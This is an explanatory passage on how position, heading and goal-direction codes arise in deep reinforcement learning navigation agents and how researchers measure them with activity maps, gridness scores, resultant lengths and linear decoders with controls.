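# Self-location and goal-direction codes in deep reinforcement learning navigation agents

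## Navigation agents, spatial cells and the question of what an agent knows

A navigation agent is a program, here a neural network, that steers a body through a simulated space toward a goal. In deep reinforcement learning, the network learns to do this by trial and error. The simulator gives a numerical reward when the body reaches the goal, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network's connection weights to make the actions that led to the reward more likely. Programmers often don't build in a map or a route planner, but after training, the activity of the network's artificial neurons, called units, often varies with where the agent is, which way it faces and where a goal it has already visited lies. If an observer can read a quantity such as position from a pattern of activity, that pattern is a code for the quantity, whether or not the agent uses it.

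Some of these units closely resemble cells that neuroscientists had earlier recorded in rats, and much of the subject's vocabulary comes from this resemblance. A question specific to this subject is whether being able to read a goal's location from an agent's activity shows only that the agent knows where the goal is, or also that it is choosing to go there.

### One episode, step by step

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, placed their agent in a simulated square arena, 2.5 metres on a side, with an unmarked goal on the floor. The design copies the Morris water maze, a laboratory test in which a rodent swims in a pool of opaque water until it finds a hidden platform. An episode, one run of the task, lasts 5,400 simulator steps, or about 90 seconds. The goal location, the textures and the position of the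 one coloured cue inside the arena change with each episode. The distant buildings stay the same across episodes, and because the simulator draws them as if infinitely far away, they indicate direction but not distance.

Within the episode one cycle repeats:

1. An observation arrives. It consists of a small colour image of whatever lies in front of the agent, plus the previous action and the latest reward; one part of the network also receives noisy readings of the agent's own velocity. The observation is partial. Two different spots can look the same, and the image never shows the goal.
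2. The network combines the observation with its hidden state, the activity it carries over from one time step to the next, and computes a new hidden state. This is its memory.
3. The policy, the part of the agent that turns observations and memory into action probabilities, assigns a probability to each of six actions, such as rotating slightly or accelerating forward. The program draws one action according to those probabilities and repeats it for four simulator steps, which leaves about 1,350 decisions per episode.
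4. If the body reaches the goal, the agent gets 10 points and the simulator moves it to another random spot. The goal stays where it was, and the agent has to get back to it as often as it can before time runs out.

The forced move makes the task a test of both goal memory and self-location. Until the agent first reaches the goal, it can only search. After that, it can go straight back if it remembers where the goal is and works out where the simulator has just put it. In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) timed this in mazes with the same rule. In a small maze with a new random goal each episode, their best agent took an average of 14.0 seconds to reach the goal the first time and 7.1 seconds for each later arrival. The position they decoded from its memory became uncertain right after each move and more certain as the agent looked around.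 In a larger maze, the same design took 15.4 seconds and then 15.0, so anything it remembered about the goal barely shortened the trip back.

Not every task requires the agent to remember a goal. *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2023) uses a simplified, two-dimensional water maze with the platform in the same place in every episode, so training can store its location in the connection weights. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), the instruction gives the goal as a displacement to travel. The program around Banino and colleagues' agent saves the agent's position-related activity when it reaches the goal, then feeds it back as an extra input for the rest of the episode. Finding a goal location in an agent's activity therefore means something different in each case, because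 the agent obtained it differently.

### Memory in recurrent networks

A feedforward network computes its output from the current observation alone. A recurrent network also uses its hidden state h from the previous step, computing h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)), where x is the new input. In the simplest version of f, each new input partly overwrites the hidden state, so information about a goal fades well before a thousand steps have passed.

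Gates are the usual remedy. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, introduced the LSTM, whose units contain a memory cell with learned gates. An input gate controls what enters the cell, and an output gate controls when the stored value affects the rest of the network. Later versions added a gate for erasing. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed a simpler design with two gates, now known as the gated recurrent unit or GRU. The update gate z sets the unit's next value to z times its old value plus (1 − z) times a newly computed candidate. The reset gate controls how much of the old hidden state goes into that candidate. A unit whose update gate stays at 0.99 still holds about 37 percent of its original value after 100 steps, but at 0.9 it holds almost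 none. Since the network computes its gates from the input and the previous hidden state, it can learn to hold a value until something relevant happens and then replace it.

Whether an agent needs to represent its location depends on the task. Mirowski and colleagues (2016) found that a feedforward agent performed fairly well in mazes where the goal never moved, perhaps by following walls or reacting to familiar views, and they warned that a good score is therefore weak evidence of an ability to localise. In their I-shaped maze, the goal is in one of four arms and changes position between episodes. The feedforward agent took 9.3 seconds to find the goal and 9.0 seconds to find it again, while an LSTM agent's time fell from 15.3 seconds to 3.2. In *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025) gave an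 agent a built-in chain of units that passes a brief input along from step to step, and found that the agent's performance in its maze depended on the length of the chain.

### Training by reward and training by example

Reward says very little. It arrives rarely, and it never states which of the preceding several hundred actions deserved the credit. Actor-critic training deals with this by having the network produce two outputs. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the value of the current situation, which is the return the agent can expect if it carries on with its present policy. The return is the sum of future rewards, each shrunk according to its delay:

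G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Banino and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99, so a 10-point goal 100 decisions away adds only about 3.7 points to the present return.

Suppose the critic estimates the value of a situation at 4, the agent turns left, and the return is 6. The difference of +2 estimates the advantage of turning left there. The algorithm makes left turns more probable in similar situations and moves the critic's estimate up toward 6. A negative difference would make left turns less probable. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presented A3C, the variant that both DeepMind teams above used, in which many copies of the agent explore in parallel and update one shared set of weights. A3C adds up the actual reward from a few steps and uses the critic's estimate for the rest, so it can update before the episode ends. Nothing in the procedure gives the network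 its own location or the goal's. If a code for position appears, it is because the code helped to predict or earn reward, or was a by-product of something that did.

Banino and colleagues trained one part of their agent, the grid network, with supervised learning, giving it the correct output at every step. The network received movement signals and occasional visual fixes, and learned to output the activity of simulated place and head-direction cells, which the researchers computed from the agent's true position and heading. A separate LSTM chose the actions and learned from reward, and the two parts shared no error signals. A network trained to report position can be expected to contain a code for position, though the form of that code may be surprising.

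Many agents fall in between. Mirowski and colleagues used auxiliary losses, which are extra training targets added to the reward objective. Their agents had to predict the depth of the scene or whether they had already visited their current location, and the labels for the second target came from adding up the agent's velocity over time. These targets gave the agents some spatial information during training. Reward alone can be enough for units to become selective for places. Lin and colleagues trained an actor-critic agent with first-person vision and no explicit geometric cues, and it developed units with localised place fields, although they had based its chain of units on ideas about the hippocampus.

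### Place, heading, grid and border cells

The terms used to describe spatial codes in navigation agents come from earlier findings in animals. Place cells fire when an animal is in a particular region of its surroundings; John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported them in the rat hippocampus in 1971. Head-direction cells fire when the animal's head points in a certain direction, wherever the animal is; James Ranck described them in 1984. Each grid cell fires at many places, which together form a repeating triangular lattice over the floor. Torkel Hafting, Marianne Fyhn, Sturla Molden and Edvard and May-Britt Moser discovered this pattern in 2005 in the entorhinal cortex, a region that feeds into the hippocampus. Border cells fire along the walls or edges of an enclosure; Trygve Solstad and colleagues identified them, also in the entorhinal cortex, in 2008.

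A single grid cell is a poor guide to location because it fires equally at every point of its lattice. But grid cells are grouped into modules, each with its own lattice, so a combination of active cells, one from each module, can identify a place that no single cell could. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, explain why this suits path integration, which means keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. With place cells, the update is easy because the active cell and the movement together determine the next active cell, but every location needs its own cell. Fewer cells could cover more ground if each had several irregularly scattered fields, but each combination of active cells would then need its own update rule. The cells in a grid module share one lattice, shifted from cell to cell, so a step north always leads from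 a given cell to the same neighbour. Dorrell and Whittington regard the link to path integration as well established. There is much more disagreement about why this particular code evolved.

The artificial counterparts of animals' spatial cells are place-like units, which are active mainly in one region of the environment; grid-like units, whose activity peaks at the corners of a triangular lattice; and heading units, whose activity depends on the compass direction the agent faces. These units resemble the cells in their patterns of activity, and researchers score the resemblance with measures borrowed from animal studies.

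### Two frames for a direction

A head-direction cell codes direction in an allocentric frame, which is fixed to the world, as in "north" or a distance from the start. An egocentric frame moves with the body, as in "30 degrees to the left". The two are easy to confuse, and a claim that a network codes the direction of the goal means little without a specified frame.

If the agent is at (2,1) and the goal is at (5,5), with the first coordinate running east and the second north, the displacement from agent to goal is (5 − 2, 5 − 1) = (3,4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Its bearing, measured from east toward north, is arctan(4/3), or about 53 degrees. This bearing is the allocentric goal direction, and it doesn't change when the agent turns on the spot.

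To act on the 53-degree bearing, the agent also needs its heading. North is at 90 degrees on the same scale, so for an agent facing north the goal lies 90 − 53 = 37 degrees to the right. If the agent turns to face east, the goal lies 53 degrees to its left. In Liu and Borisyuk's simulator, one turning action rotates the agent by 0.2 radians, about 11.5 degrees, so the north-facing agent would need three right turns to point almost at the goal. When the goal is in plain view, the agent can skip this arithmetic and keep the goal in the middle of the image. When the goal is hidden, the network has to combine a remembered location with the present position and heading, or the agent has to rely on a habit or a search. The straight-line bearing also doesn't account for walls, and if one stands between the agent and the goal, the best first move may point away from the goal.

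### Three explanations of a missed goal

Suppose the agent at (2,1) walks close by (5,5) and keeps going. It reached the goal earlier in the episode, so it could have stored the goal's location.

An agent that fails to reach a goal may never have registered it, or its hidden state may not have retained the location. The agent may also have the goal's location right but its own position wrong, which can easily happen just after the simulator has moved it. Or it may be unable to get there because a door is shut or its control is too coarse. Liu and Borisyuk's agent, for example, covers half the width of the platform with every forward step, so it can fail to line up with a target it has located correctly.

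An agent that passes the goal may be heading for something else. The mazes of Mirowski and colleagues also contained apples, worth 1 point against 10 for the goal. Some runs clipped the rewards to stabilise training, and in those runs the agent did not distinguish an apple from a goal. If such an agent passes the goal on its way to an apple, it is doing what its training rewarded. An agent can also pursue the wrong thing, less obviously, when the reward has no flaw. If the goal always lay in the same corner during training, an agent could have learned to seek the corner, and nobody would notice until the goal moved. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in new conditions competently pursues something other than the goal its designers intended.

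An agent's path alone is often not enough to determine what it knows. Liu and Borisyuk sorted their agents' trajectories into five types, including getting stuck, circling, testing one corner after another, and navigating directly. Their automatic classifier agreed with human labels about 80 percent of the time. Some of the errors illustrate the problem, since an agent that happens to guess the right corner leaves much the same track as one that went straight to a remembered platform.

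Researchers can investigate part of this by training a decoder, a separate model that predicts a quantity from a network's activity without changing the network. Decoders are often simple linear models. If one recovers the goal's location, (5,5), as the agent walks past, the agent probably registered the goal, but it may have been unable to reach it or may have been heading somewhere else. Successful decoding also doesn't show that the agent uses the goal's location to choose its actions. In Banino and colleagues' agent, the actor and the critic read from the same LSTM, and the critic can use the goal's location to predict reward, because the remaining distance affects how much reward to expect. The LSTM could therefore contain a goal code that helps the critic predict reward while the policy steers by something else. To test whether the policy uses the goal code, researchers have to move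 the goal, block the route or alter the goal code and see where the agent goes.

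## How position, heading and goal direction are read from a network

Researchers have to find a goal code before they can alter it. They can plot each unit's activity against the agent's position or heading, or train a decoder on many units at once. Some single-unit measures borrowed from animal studies are misleading for artificial units, or for agents that spend their time walking straight to a reward.

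### Activity maps

An activity map shows how active one unit is, on average, at each place on the floor. Researchers freeze the trained network's weights, let the agent run, and record its position and the activity of every unit at each step. They then divide the floor into small squares, or bins, and compute for each bin

map value = (sum of the unit's activity over the steps spent in the bin) ÷ (number of steps spent in the bin)

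Dividing a unit's summed activity in each bin by the number of steps the agent spent there prevents uneven coverage from looking like a preference for a place. If a unit's activity is always exactly 1 and the agent spends 100 steps in one bin and 10 in another, the sums are 100 and 10, but both averages are 1. In animal recordings, the number of electrical spikes from the cell is divided by the time in seconds that the animal spent in the bin. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* used bins 3 cm wide and smoothed both the spike counts and the times over neighbouring bins before dividing.

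Liu and Borisyuk built their maps in 2023 from 216 episodes, 116 of which started along the edge of the arena. For each of 900 points on the floor of the 300-unit-wide arena, they weighted every recorded activation by exp(−d/20), where d is the agent's distance from that point. They describe the result as a weighted average, but their printed formula divides by the total number of recorded steps instead of the sum of the weights. If applied as printed, the formula has the same problem as the example above, and a unit with constant activity would appear most active wherever the agent spent most of its time.

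A simulator lets researchers sample every location equally, even if the agent would normally visit some more often than others. In *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations*, Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022) placed their agent at every point of a 25 × 25 grid, facing each of six directions, and recorded its units' activity. This works because their network is feedforward. In a recurrent network, activity at a given location also depends on how the agent got there, so recordings from arbitrary placements may capture hidden states that never occur during normal movement.

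### The gridness score

The gridness score measures how closely an activity map resembles a triangular lattice. It starts with the map's autocorrelogram. Lay a copy of the map over the original, slide the copy some distance east and north, and compute the Pearson correlation between the overlapping bins. This is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of values rise and fall together. Doing so for every possible shift (a, b) gives a new picture:

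r(a, b) = correlation between m(x, y) and m(x − a, y − b)

where m is the activity map. With no shift the correlation is 1. For a lattice, it rises again whenever the shift carries one activity peak onto another, so the autocorrelogram of a grid-like unit has a central peak with six more around it, 60 degrees apart. *Intrinsic Bipolar Head‐Direction Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex* skipped any shift that left fewer than 20 overlapping bins, since a correlation over so few bins is unreliable.

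Next, researchers cut out a ring that contains the six outer peaks. They leave out the centre because it would match itself at any rotation. They turn the ring in steps of 30 degrees and correlate each turned copy with the original. Turning by 60 or 120 degrees puts peaks on peaks, while 30, 90 or 150 degrees puts peaks on gaps. *Perineuronal nets stabilize the grid cell network* gives the usual formula:

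gridness = min(r₆₀, r₁₂₀) − max(r₃₀, r₉₀, r₁₅₀)

If the correlations at 60 and 120 degrees are 0.70 and 0.65, and those at 30, 90 and 150 degrees are −0.20, −0.10 and −0.25, the score is 0.65 − (−0.10) = 0.75. A square lattice gets a low score because it matches itself at 90 degrees, which makes the subtracted term large.

Papers calculate the score differently, which changes its value. Banino and colleagues began with a ring 8 bins in radius, widened it by 2 bins at a time up to 20, and kept the highest score. *Visual cue-related activity of cells in the medial entorhinal cortex during navigation* also tried several rings, but took the larger of the 60- and 120-degree correlations and subtracted the smallest of the other three. The example scores 0.95 by that rule. A unit's score from one paper therefore can't be compared with a threshold from another.

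### Thresholds from shuffled maps and untrained networks

A map with a few randomly placed patches of activity, or fields, can get a positive gridness score by chance. Banino and colleagues estimated how often this happens by shuffling the fields in each unit's map. They separated the fields with a watershed algorithm, which divides a map into regions around its peaks. They then moved each field's peak to a random bin and rebuilt the field around it, keeping its bins as close to the peak as possible. They shuffled each map 100 times and set the threshold at 0.37, the score that only 5 percent of the shuffled maps exceeded. The units of 500 untrained networks gave a lower threshold, so they kept 0.37.

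A unit that scores higher than the shuffled maps has fields arranged more regularly than expected for their number and size. Scoring higher than the untrained networks means that the unit is more regular than random connection weights tend to produce. One random map in twenty still passes each comparison. In a layer of 512 units, that would be about 26 false grid-like units, so a reported proportion of grid-like units means little unless it is well above 5 percent.

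Animal studies more often shuffle time. *Large-scale two-photon calcium imaging in freely moving mice* shifted each cell's whole activity record along the animal's path by a random interval of at least 30 seconds, wrapped the end round to the beginning, and repeated this 1,000 times per cell. The shifted record is as smooth as the real one but no longer lines up with the animal's position. Scrambling the time points would destroy the smoothness as well. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) compared these procedures on brain responses to natural stimuli and found that scrambling gave by far the narrowest spread of chance correlations. A threshold based on scrambled data would therefore be too easy to pass. The paper also notes that no true chance distribution exists to check any of the methods against, so choosing a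 shuffle partly means deciding what counts as chance.

### Resultant length for heading

To measure how strongly a unit depends on heading, researchers average its activity within bins of direction, as they do for places. They treat each bin as an arrow that points in the bin's direction α and is as long as the average activity β, and add the arrows together. The mean resultant length is

R = √[(Σ β cos α)² + (Σ β sin α)²] ÷ Σ β

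It is 0 if the arrows cancel and 1 if all the activity falls in one bin. With four bins, measured from east toward north as before:

| Heading | α | β | β cos α | β sin α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0° | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| North | 90° | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| West | 180° | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| South | 270° | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | | 11 | 4 | 3 |

The summed arrow has length √(4² + 3²) = 5, so R = 5/11, or about 0.45. The arrow points at arctan(3/4), or about 37 degrees, which is the unit's preferred heading.

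Banino and colleagues used 20 bins and counted a unit as heading-tuned if R exceeded 0.47. Under the Rayleigh test, directions drawn uniformly at random would produce a resultant at least this long 1 percent of the time. With fewer bins the test requires a longer resultant, so the unit in the table, with an R of 0.45, falls short by more than 0.02.

R can also be low for a unit that depends strongly on heading. If the activity is 5 for north and south and 1 for east and west, the arrows cancel and R is 0. Liu and Borisyuk show a unit of this general kind, whose activity rises and falls several times around the circle, and say that their measure misses it. For cells with two opposite preferred directions, doubling every angle before the calculation solves the problem, and *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation* used this method. In the example, north and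 south both become 180 degrees, east and west both become 0, and R becomes 8/12, or 0.67.

A cell can't fire fewer than zero spikes, but an artificial unit's activity can have any baseline, which also affects R. Adding 5 to every bin in the table doesn't change how the unit's activity depends on heading, but it lowers R to 5/31, or 0.16. Liu and Borisyuk subtract the mean from each map, compute one resultant for the bins above average and another for those below, and average the two lengths. This removes the baseline, but their scores aren't comparable with those of Banino and colleagues.

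### What counts as a place-like unit

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng define a unit's field as the area around its peak activity where activity is at least 15 percent of the peak. They class the unit as place-like if the field covers less than half of the arena and its centre stays within 5 percent of the arena's size across the maps for all six headings. If the field instead keeps a fixed distance and direction from where the agent is facing, they class the unit as an egocentric vector unit. Without the comparison across headings, a unit that responds to a particular view could be mistaken for a place-like one.

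Many animal studies use spatial information instead, which measures how much an observer would learn about position from the cell's activity. In *Home, head direction stability, and grid cell distortion*, it is the average over the floor of

r(x) log₂(r(x)/r̄)

where r(x) is the activity at place x and r̄ the overall mean, with each place weighted by the time the animal spent there. A cell passes if its score exceeds 95 percent of those from time-shifted records. This says that activity depends on place in some way, but a grid cell can pass too.

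Units active along a wall could also meet the criteria for a place-like field, because a narrow strip beside one wall covers far less than half the arena and needn't move with heading. Banino and colleagues therefore computed a border score, (b − c)/(b + c), where b is the mean activity near a wall and c is the mean activity away from all the walls, and kept the highest value among the four walls. A unit with b = 0.9 and c = 0.3 scores 0.5. The categories can overlap even with careful criteria. In *Convergence of location, direction, and theta in the rat anteroventral thalamic nucleus*, 20 of 158 cells in one class of heading cells also passed the test for place cells, although their fields were much broader.

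### When a map follows the agent's path

Suppose an agent always circles the arena clockwise along the walls, so that it faces east whenever it is beside the north wall. One of its units is active only beside the middle of that wall, whichever way the agent faces. All of the unit's activity therefore falls in the east bin, and its resultant length is 1, the maximum. Turning the agent on the spot would show that the unit doesn't depend on heading, but the agent never turns there.

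A cell can appear tuned to heading because it is tuned to place and the animal samples headings unevenly, a possibility neuroscientists call the distributive hypothesis. The same could plausibly happen in trained agents, since Liu and Borisyuk's agents often circled, and Liu and Borisyuk note that the shapes of the routes are visible in the activity maps. To test the hypothesis, *Grid cells are modulated by local head direction* redistributed each grid cell's spikes along the animal's actual path according to place alone. The real heading maps still differed from the redistributed ones in an average of 7.3 out of 20 bins in mice and 4.1 in rats, so place tuning and the path did not fully explain the heading tuning. *Environment geometry alters subiculum boundary vector cell receptive fields* calculated the heading map that place tuning would produce and subtracted that map's resultant length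 from the observed map's. *Directional Tuning of Phase Precession Properties in the Hippocampus* instead fits place and heading together, treating activity as the product of a place term and a heading term. This reduces the bias, which is usually worst at the walls, where animals seldom face certain directions.

Goals make the sampling even more uneven. The animals in *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation* spent most of each session near the goal. The researchers divided the arena into 64 squares, found the one with the least data, and randomly discarded data from the others until all 64 had the same amount. One rarely visited square therefore limits how much data can be kept. With a simulated agent, it may be easier to record more episodes from chosen starting points.

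Researchers can measure a single unit's tuning to goal direction much as they measure its tuning to heading. *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation* laid out 986 candidate points and, for each one, calculated the animal's heading minus the bearing from the animal to the point, so 0 degrees meant that the animal was facing the point. The team then corrected for how often each relative direction occurred at each place in the maze. This correction is especially important in a competent agent, which faces its goal much of the time and whose goal direction is therefore easy to confuse with the action it is about to take. With so many candidate points, some will fit well by chance, so any shuffled data must go through the same search.

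### Reading a population with ridge regression

Examining units individually can miss information they carry together. *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses* (2016) describes a network that learned to estimate its own location. All of its hidden units received the current heading as an input, and the network used it to work out location, but the activity of individual units varied little or not at all with heading. Someone who inspected only the heading maps would have wrongly concluded that the network did not use heading.

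A linear decoder combines all the units. If h is the list of activities at one step, the decoder's prediction is

ŷ = Ah + b

where A holds one weight per unit for each predicted quantity and b is a constant. Ridge regression picks the A and b that minimise

Σ ‖y − (Ah + b)‖² + λ‖A‖²

The first term is the squared error summed over the recorded steps, where y is the true value. The second penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) used this method to predict two coordinates from the 512 units of a GRU agent that forages for food and water. Some of those units stayed inactive for entire episodes, so the data couldn't determine their weights. Similarly, if two units have almost identical activity, weights of 1,000 and −999 may fit the data as well as 0.5 and 0.5. The penalty rules out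 the larger pair, which would turn a small difference between the units in new data into a large prediction error.

Decoders for heading and goal direction usually predict cos θ and sin θ separately, because both change smoothly around the whole circle. A decoder trained on raw degrees treats headings of 359 and 1 degrees as nearly a full circle apart, although they are almost the same, and their average, 180 degrees, points the opposite way. *A Comparison of Neural Decoding Methods and Population Coding* predicted the cosine and sine of animals' headings and converted the outputs back into angles. For the 53-degree goal direction in the earlier example, the targets are cos θ = 0.6 and sin θ = 0.8. If the decoder returns 0.3 and 0.4, the recovered angle is still 53 degrees, because the angle depends only on their ratio and signs.

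### Splitting the data and scoring the decoder

An agent's hidden state and position change only a little from one step to the next. If researchers randomly assign individual steps to training and test sets, almost every test step has a near-copy in the training set, and a decoder can do well by memorising. Researchers can prevent this by fitting the decoder on some whole episodes and testing it on others.

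Published work doesn't always test the decoder on episodes it hasn't seen. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained on the first 75 percent of each episode and tested on the last 25 percent, to stop the decoder from exploiting short-range continuity. Banino and colleagues (2018) collected 200 episodes, starting each recording after the agent had reached the goal and the simulator had moved the agent. They fitted the decoder on steps after the first 21 and tested it on four steps sampled from those 21, skipping the first 8 to give the agent time to work out where it was. They split the data by episode only to choose the decoder's regularization penalty. Although they call the test data fully independent, the decoder had seen later steps from the same episodes, with the same goal and decor, so activity that only identified the episode could have helped it. The comparison between their agents is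 more reliable than the absolute scores, because every agent's decoder could have benefited in the same way.

They scored their decoders with the Pearson correlation between predicted and true values, averaging the results for sine and cosine when decoding angles. Constant errors of scale or offset don't lower this score. If the true distances to the goal are 1, 2 and 3 metres and the decoder returns 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1 although every answer is a metre too high. Similarly, if an angle decoder halves every cosine and gets every sine right, both correlations are still 1, but it returns about 63 degrees for a true bearing of 45.

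The root-mean-square error, or RMSE, is the square root of the average squared error, and it has the same units as the quantity being decoded. The three distances above have an RMSE of 1 metre. Whether that is good depends on the size of the arena. In a square 2.5 metres on a side, always guessing the centre gives an RMSE of 2.5/√6, or 1.02 metres, if the agent visits all places equally, so an RMSE of 1 metre would be hardly better than no decoding at all. Simmons-Edler and colleagues predicted how far the agent had moved or would move over various intervals, and compared their RMSE with a baseline from the average displacement. They needed a baseline because the agent can move farther in longer intervals, so the error tends to grow even if the code is equally good. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* addresses the same problem by dividing each error by the distance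 moved, so a decoder that always reports no movement scores 1.

### Controls

A recurrent network with random weights still mixes its inputs and retains traces of recent ones. If those inputs include movement, a decoder may be able to recover position from the mixture even though the agent has learned nothing. Researchers therefore run the same decoding on an untrained network as a control. They move it along the trained agent's path, because an untrained agent choosing its own actions would go to different places, and any difference in decoding might come from the routes. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) applied this control to agents without vision. It trained a decoder to draw the open floor of a house from the agent's final memory, and scored the result as the area where the predicted and true floor plans overlapped, divided by the total area they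 covered. The score was 32.5 percent for the trained agent's memory and 12.5 percent for the untrained network's. The decoder could reach 12.5 percent using only an unlearned mixture of the inputs and what it had learned about typical houses.

Position may also be plain from what the agent currently sees. In Liu and Borisyuk's maze, each observation gives the colour and distance of the wall along 12 lines of sight, which narrows down the agent's location considerably. A decoder that receives only the current observation measures how much of the result this accounts for. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used such a baseline to test whether the memory of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, held its future moves. It compared decoders trained on the memory with decoders trained on the raw observation, in case the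 decoders were learning to predict the moves by themselves. The baseline is less informative with camera images, because position is seldom a weighted sum of pixel values. A linear decoder may fail on the image and succeed on the hidden state only because the network has processed the image into a form the decoder can use. That is a real finding about the network, but it doesn't show that the network remembers anything.

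Shuffled labels test the decoder itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving a decoder a task with random answers that only the decoder could have learned. They define its selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents the same formula as the standard check. For a navigation agent, one could assign each floor tile a random colour, keep the colours fixed, and train the decoder to name the colour of the tile under the agent. The agent has never encountered these colours, so a decoder that names them correctly on later visits has memorised a table. If it scores 90 percent on the real task and 85 percent on the colours, the 90 percent says little about how the network organises space.

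For quantities such as coordinates, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) retrained the decoder ten times on randomly shuffled target values and reported 1 − (real error ÷ average shuffled error). A decoder with an error of 0.4 metres would score 0.6 if the average shuffled error were 1 metre. In navigation data, as with activity maps, the shuffle should preserve the data's structure over time. A goal stays in one place for a whole episode, so swapping goals between episodes is a fairer test than shuffling them step by step.

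Decoders need to be tested in new environments because a decoder fitted in one room can succeed by relying on features specific to that room. If activity tied to the view of a red wall always occurs at (2,1), the decoder can learn that association, and its accuracy in that room won't distinguish this from a general code for coordinates. The 2023 study of blind agents tested its decoders in houses new to both the agent and the decoder. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that a single decoder per agent worked across many arenas with different layouts. They attribute this to the arenas' shared size and orientation, which gave the network a stable frame. A failure to transfer is harder to interpret, because the network may have no general code, or it may code position equally well in every room but with a different arrangement of units each time.

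### When the decoder computes the answer

Hewitt and Liang compare decoders to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* reports that neural-network decoders significantly outperformed traditional ones on the same recordings from three brain areas, so the improvement came from the decoders. A powerful decoder can establish that the information is present, but it may do a calculation that the brain or the agent never does.

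*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* uses powerful decoders with several layers. When an agent had walked along one wall, the map decoder often added a parallel wall on the other side, because it had learned that houses contain corridors. The paper therefore describes the agent's memory as necessary but not sufficient for the maps.

Linear decoders can compute less on their own than nonlinear ones, but they can still add and subtract. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports decoders that recover the agent's expected return. The paper suggests that these decoders may be indirectly counting the squares on which the agent plans to step, because that count almost fully determines the return.

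A linear decoder can also recover the displacement to a goal when the network never computes it. Suppose a network stores its own position, (2,1), and the goal's, (5,5), in separate sets of units without combining them. A decoder trained to predict the displacement will subtract one from the other and return (3,4). It can also approximate the bearing. If goals are spread evenly over a disc around the agent, the eastward displacement has a correlation of 0.94 with the cosine of the bearing, so a decoder that only subtracts would score very well. Distance is a harder test because, in a square arena where agent and goal are equally likely to be anywhere, no weighted sum of their coordinates correlates with the distance between them. If a linear decoder recovers distance there, the network must contain something more than the four coordinates in linear form, though this could be a set of localised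 fields rather than a computed distance.

### Quantities supplied to the agent

At every step, the blind agents receive their position and heading relative to the starting point, along with the coordinates of the goal. Decoding any of these from the network would show only that the network had retained its inputs. Decoding the layout of the house would show more, because the agents never receive it.

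Training an agent to predict its position has a similar effect. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' main agent doesn't receive its position, but an auxiliary loss trains it to predict that position from the same hidden state that the decoder reads. When they removed that loss, decoding fell to chance. The table lists each agent's inputs and what it had to predict beyond the quantities that reinforcement learning requires.

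| Agent | Input at each step | Extra prediction target |
|---|---|---|
| *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* | Own position and heading, goal coordinates, closeness to the goal, last action | None |
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues, main agent | The surrounding 9 × 11 squares, inventory and bodily state | Own position relative to the start |
| Vijayabaskaran and Cheng | Colour image | None |
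| Liu and Borisyuk | Wall colour and distance along 12 lines of sight | None in control agents; for others, a quantity such as the distance to the goal or the wall faced |
| Banino and colleagues, action-choosing LSTM | Processed image, last action and reward, the grid network's present activity and its activity at the goal | None |

A decoder can output a constant quantity perfectly without using the network's activity, as it could for the location of Liu and Borisyuk's platform, which never moves. The bearing to the platform varies, but only with the agent's position, so a decoder that recovers it may be reading a position code. Separating a goal code from a position code requires episodes in which the agent is in the same place but the goal lies in different directions.

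## Grid-like units and the training choices that produce them

The best-known grid-like units in artificial agents come from the grid network of Banino and colleagues. Before making the network part of an agent, they trained it alone to track a simulated rat's position, with no goal, reward or actions to choose. Other groups have since argued over how much of the result came from the need to track position and how much from the form of the outputs the network had to learn.

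### A network trained to report its position

The simulated rat foraged in a square arena 2.2 metres on a side. At each step the network received the rat's speed and the sine and cosine of its angular velocity. It received no images, so it had to path-integrate from a known start. A learned function of the rat's true starting position and heading set the network's memory at the beginning of each run.

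The three numbers entered an LSTM with 128 units. The LSTM fed a layer of 512 linear units, each computing a weighted sum of the LSTM's outputs, and this layer fed the output units. During training, dropout set each linear unit to zero with probability 0.5 at every time step.

The correct outputs were the activities of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. Each place cell i had a randomly chosen centre μᵢ, and when the rat was at x its activity was

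cᵢ = exp(−‖x − μᵢ‖²/2σ²) ÷ Σⱼ exp(−‖x − μⱼ‖²/2σ²)

where σ sets the width of the fields. The division makes the activities add up to 1. With three cells centred 0, 10 and 20 cm from the rat and a σ of 10 cm, the numerators are 1, 0.61 and 0.14, and the activities are 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. The target for a head-direction cell has a similar form,

hᵢ = exp(κ cos(φ − θᵢ)) ÷ Σⱼ exp(κ cos(φ − θⱼ))

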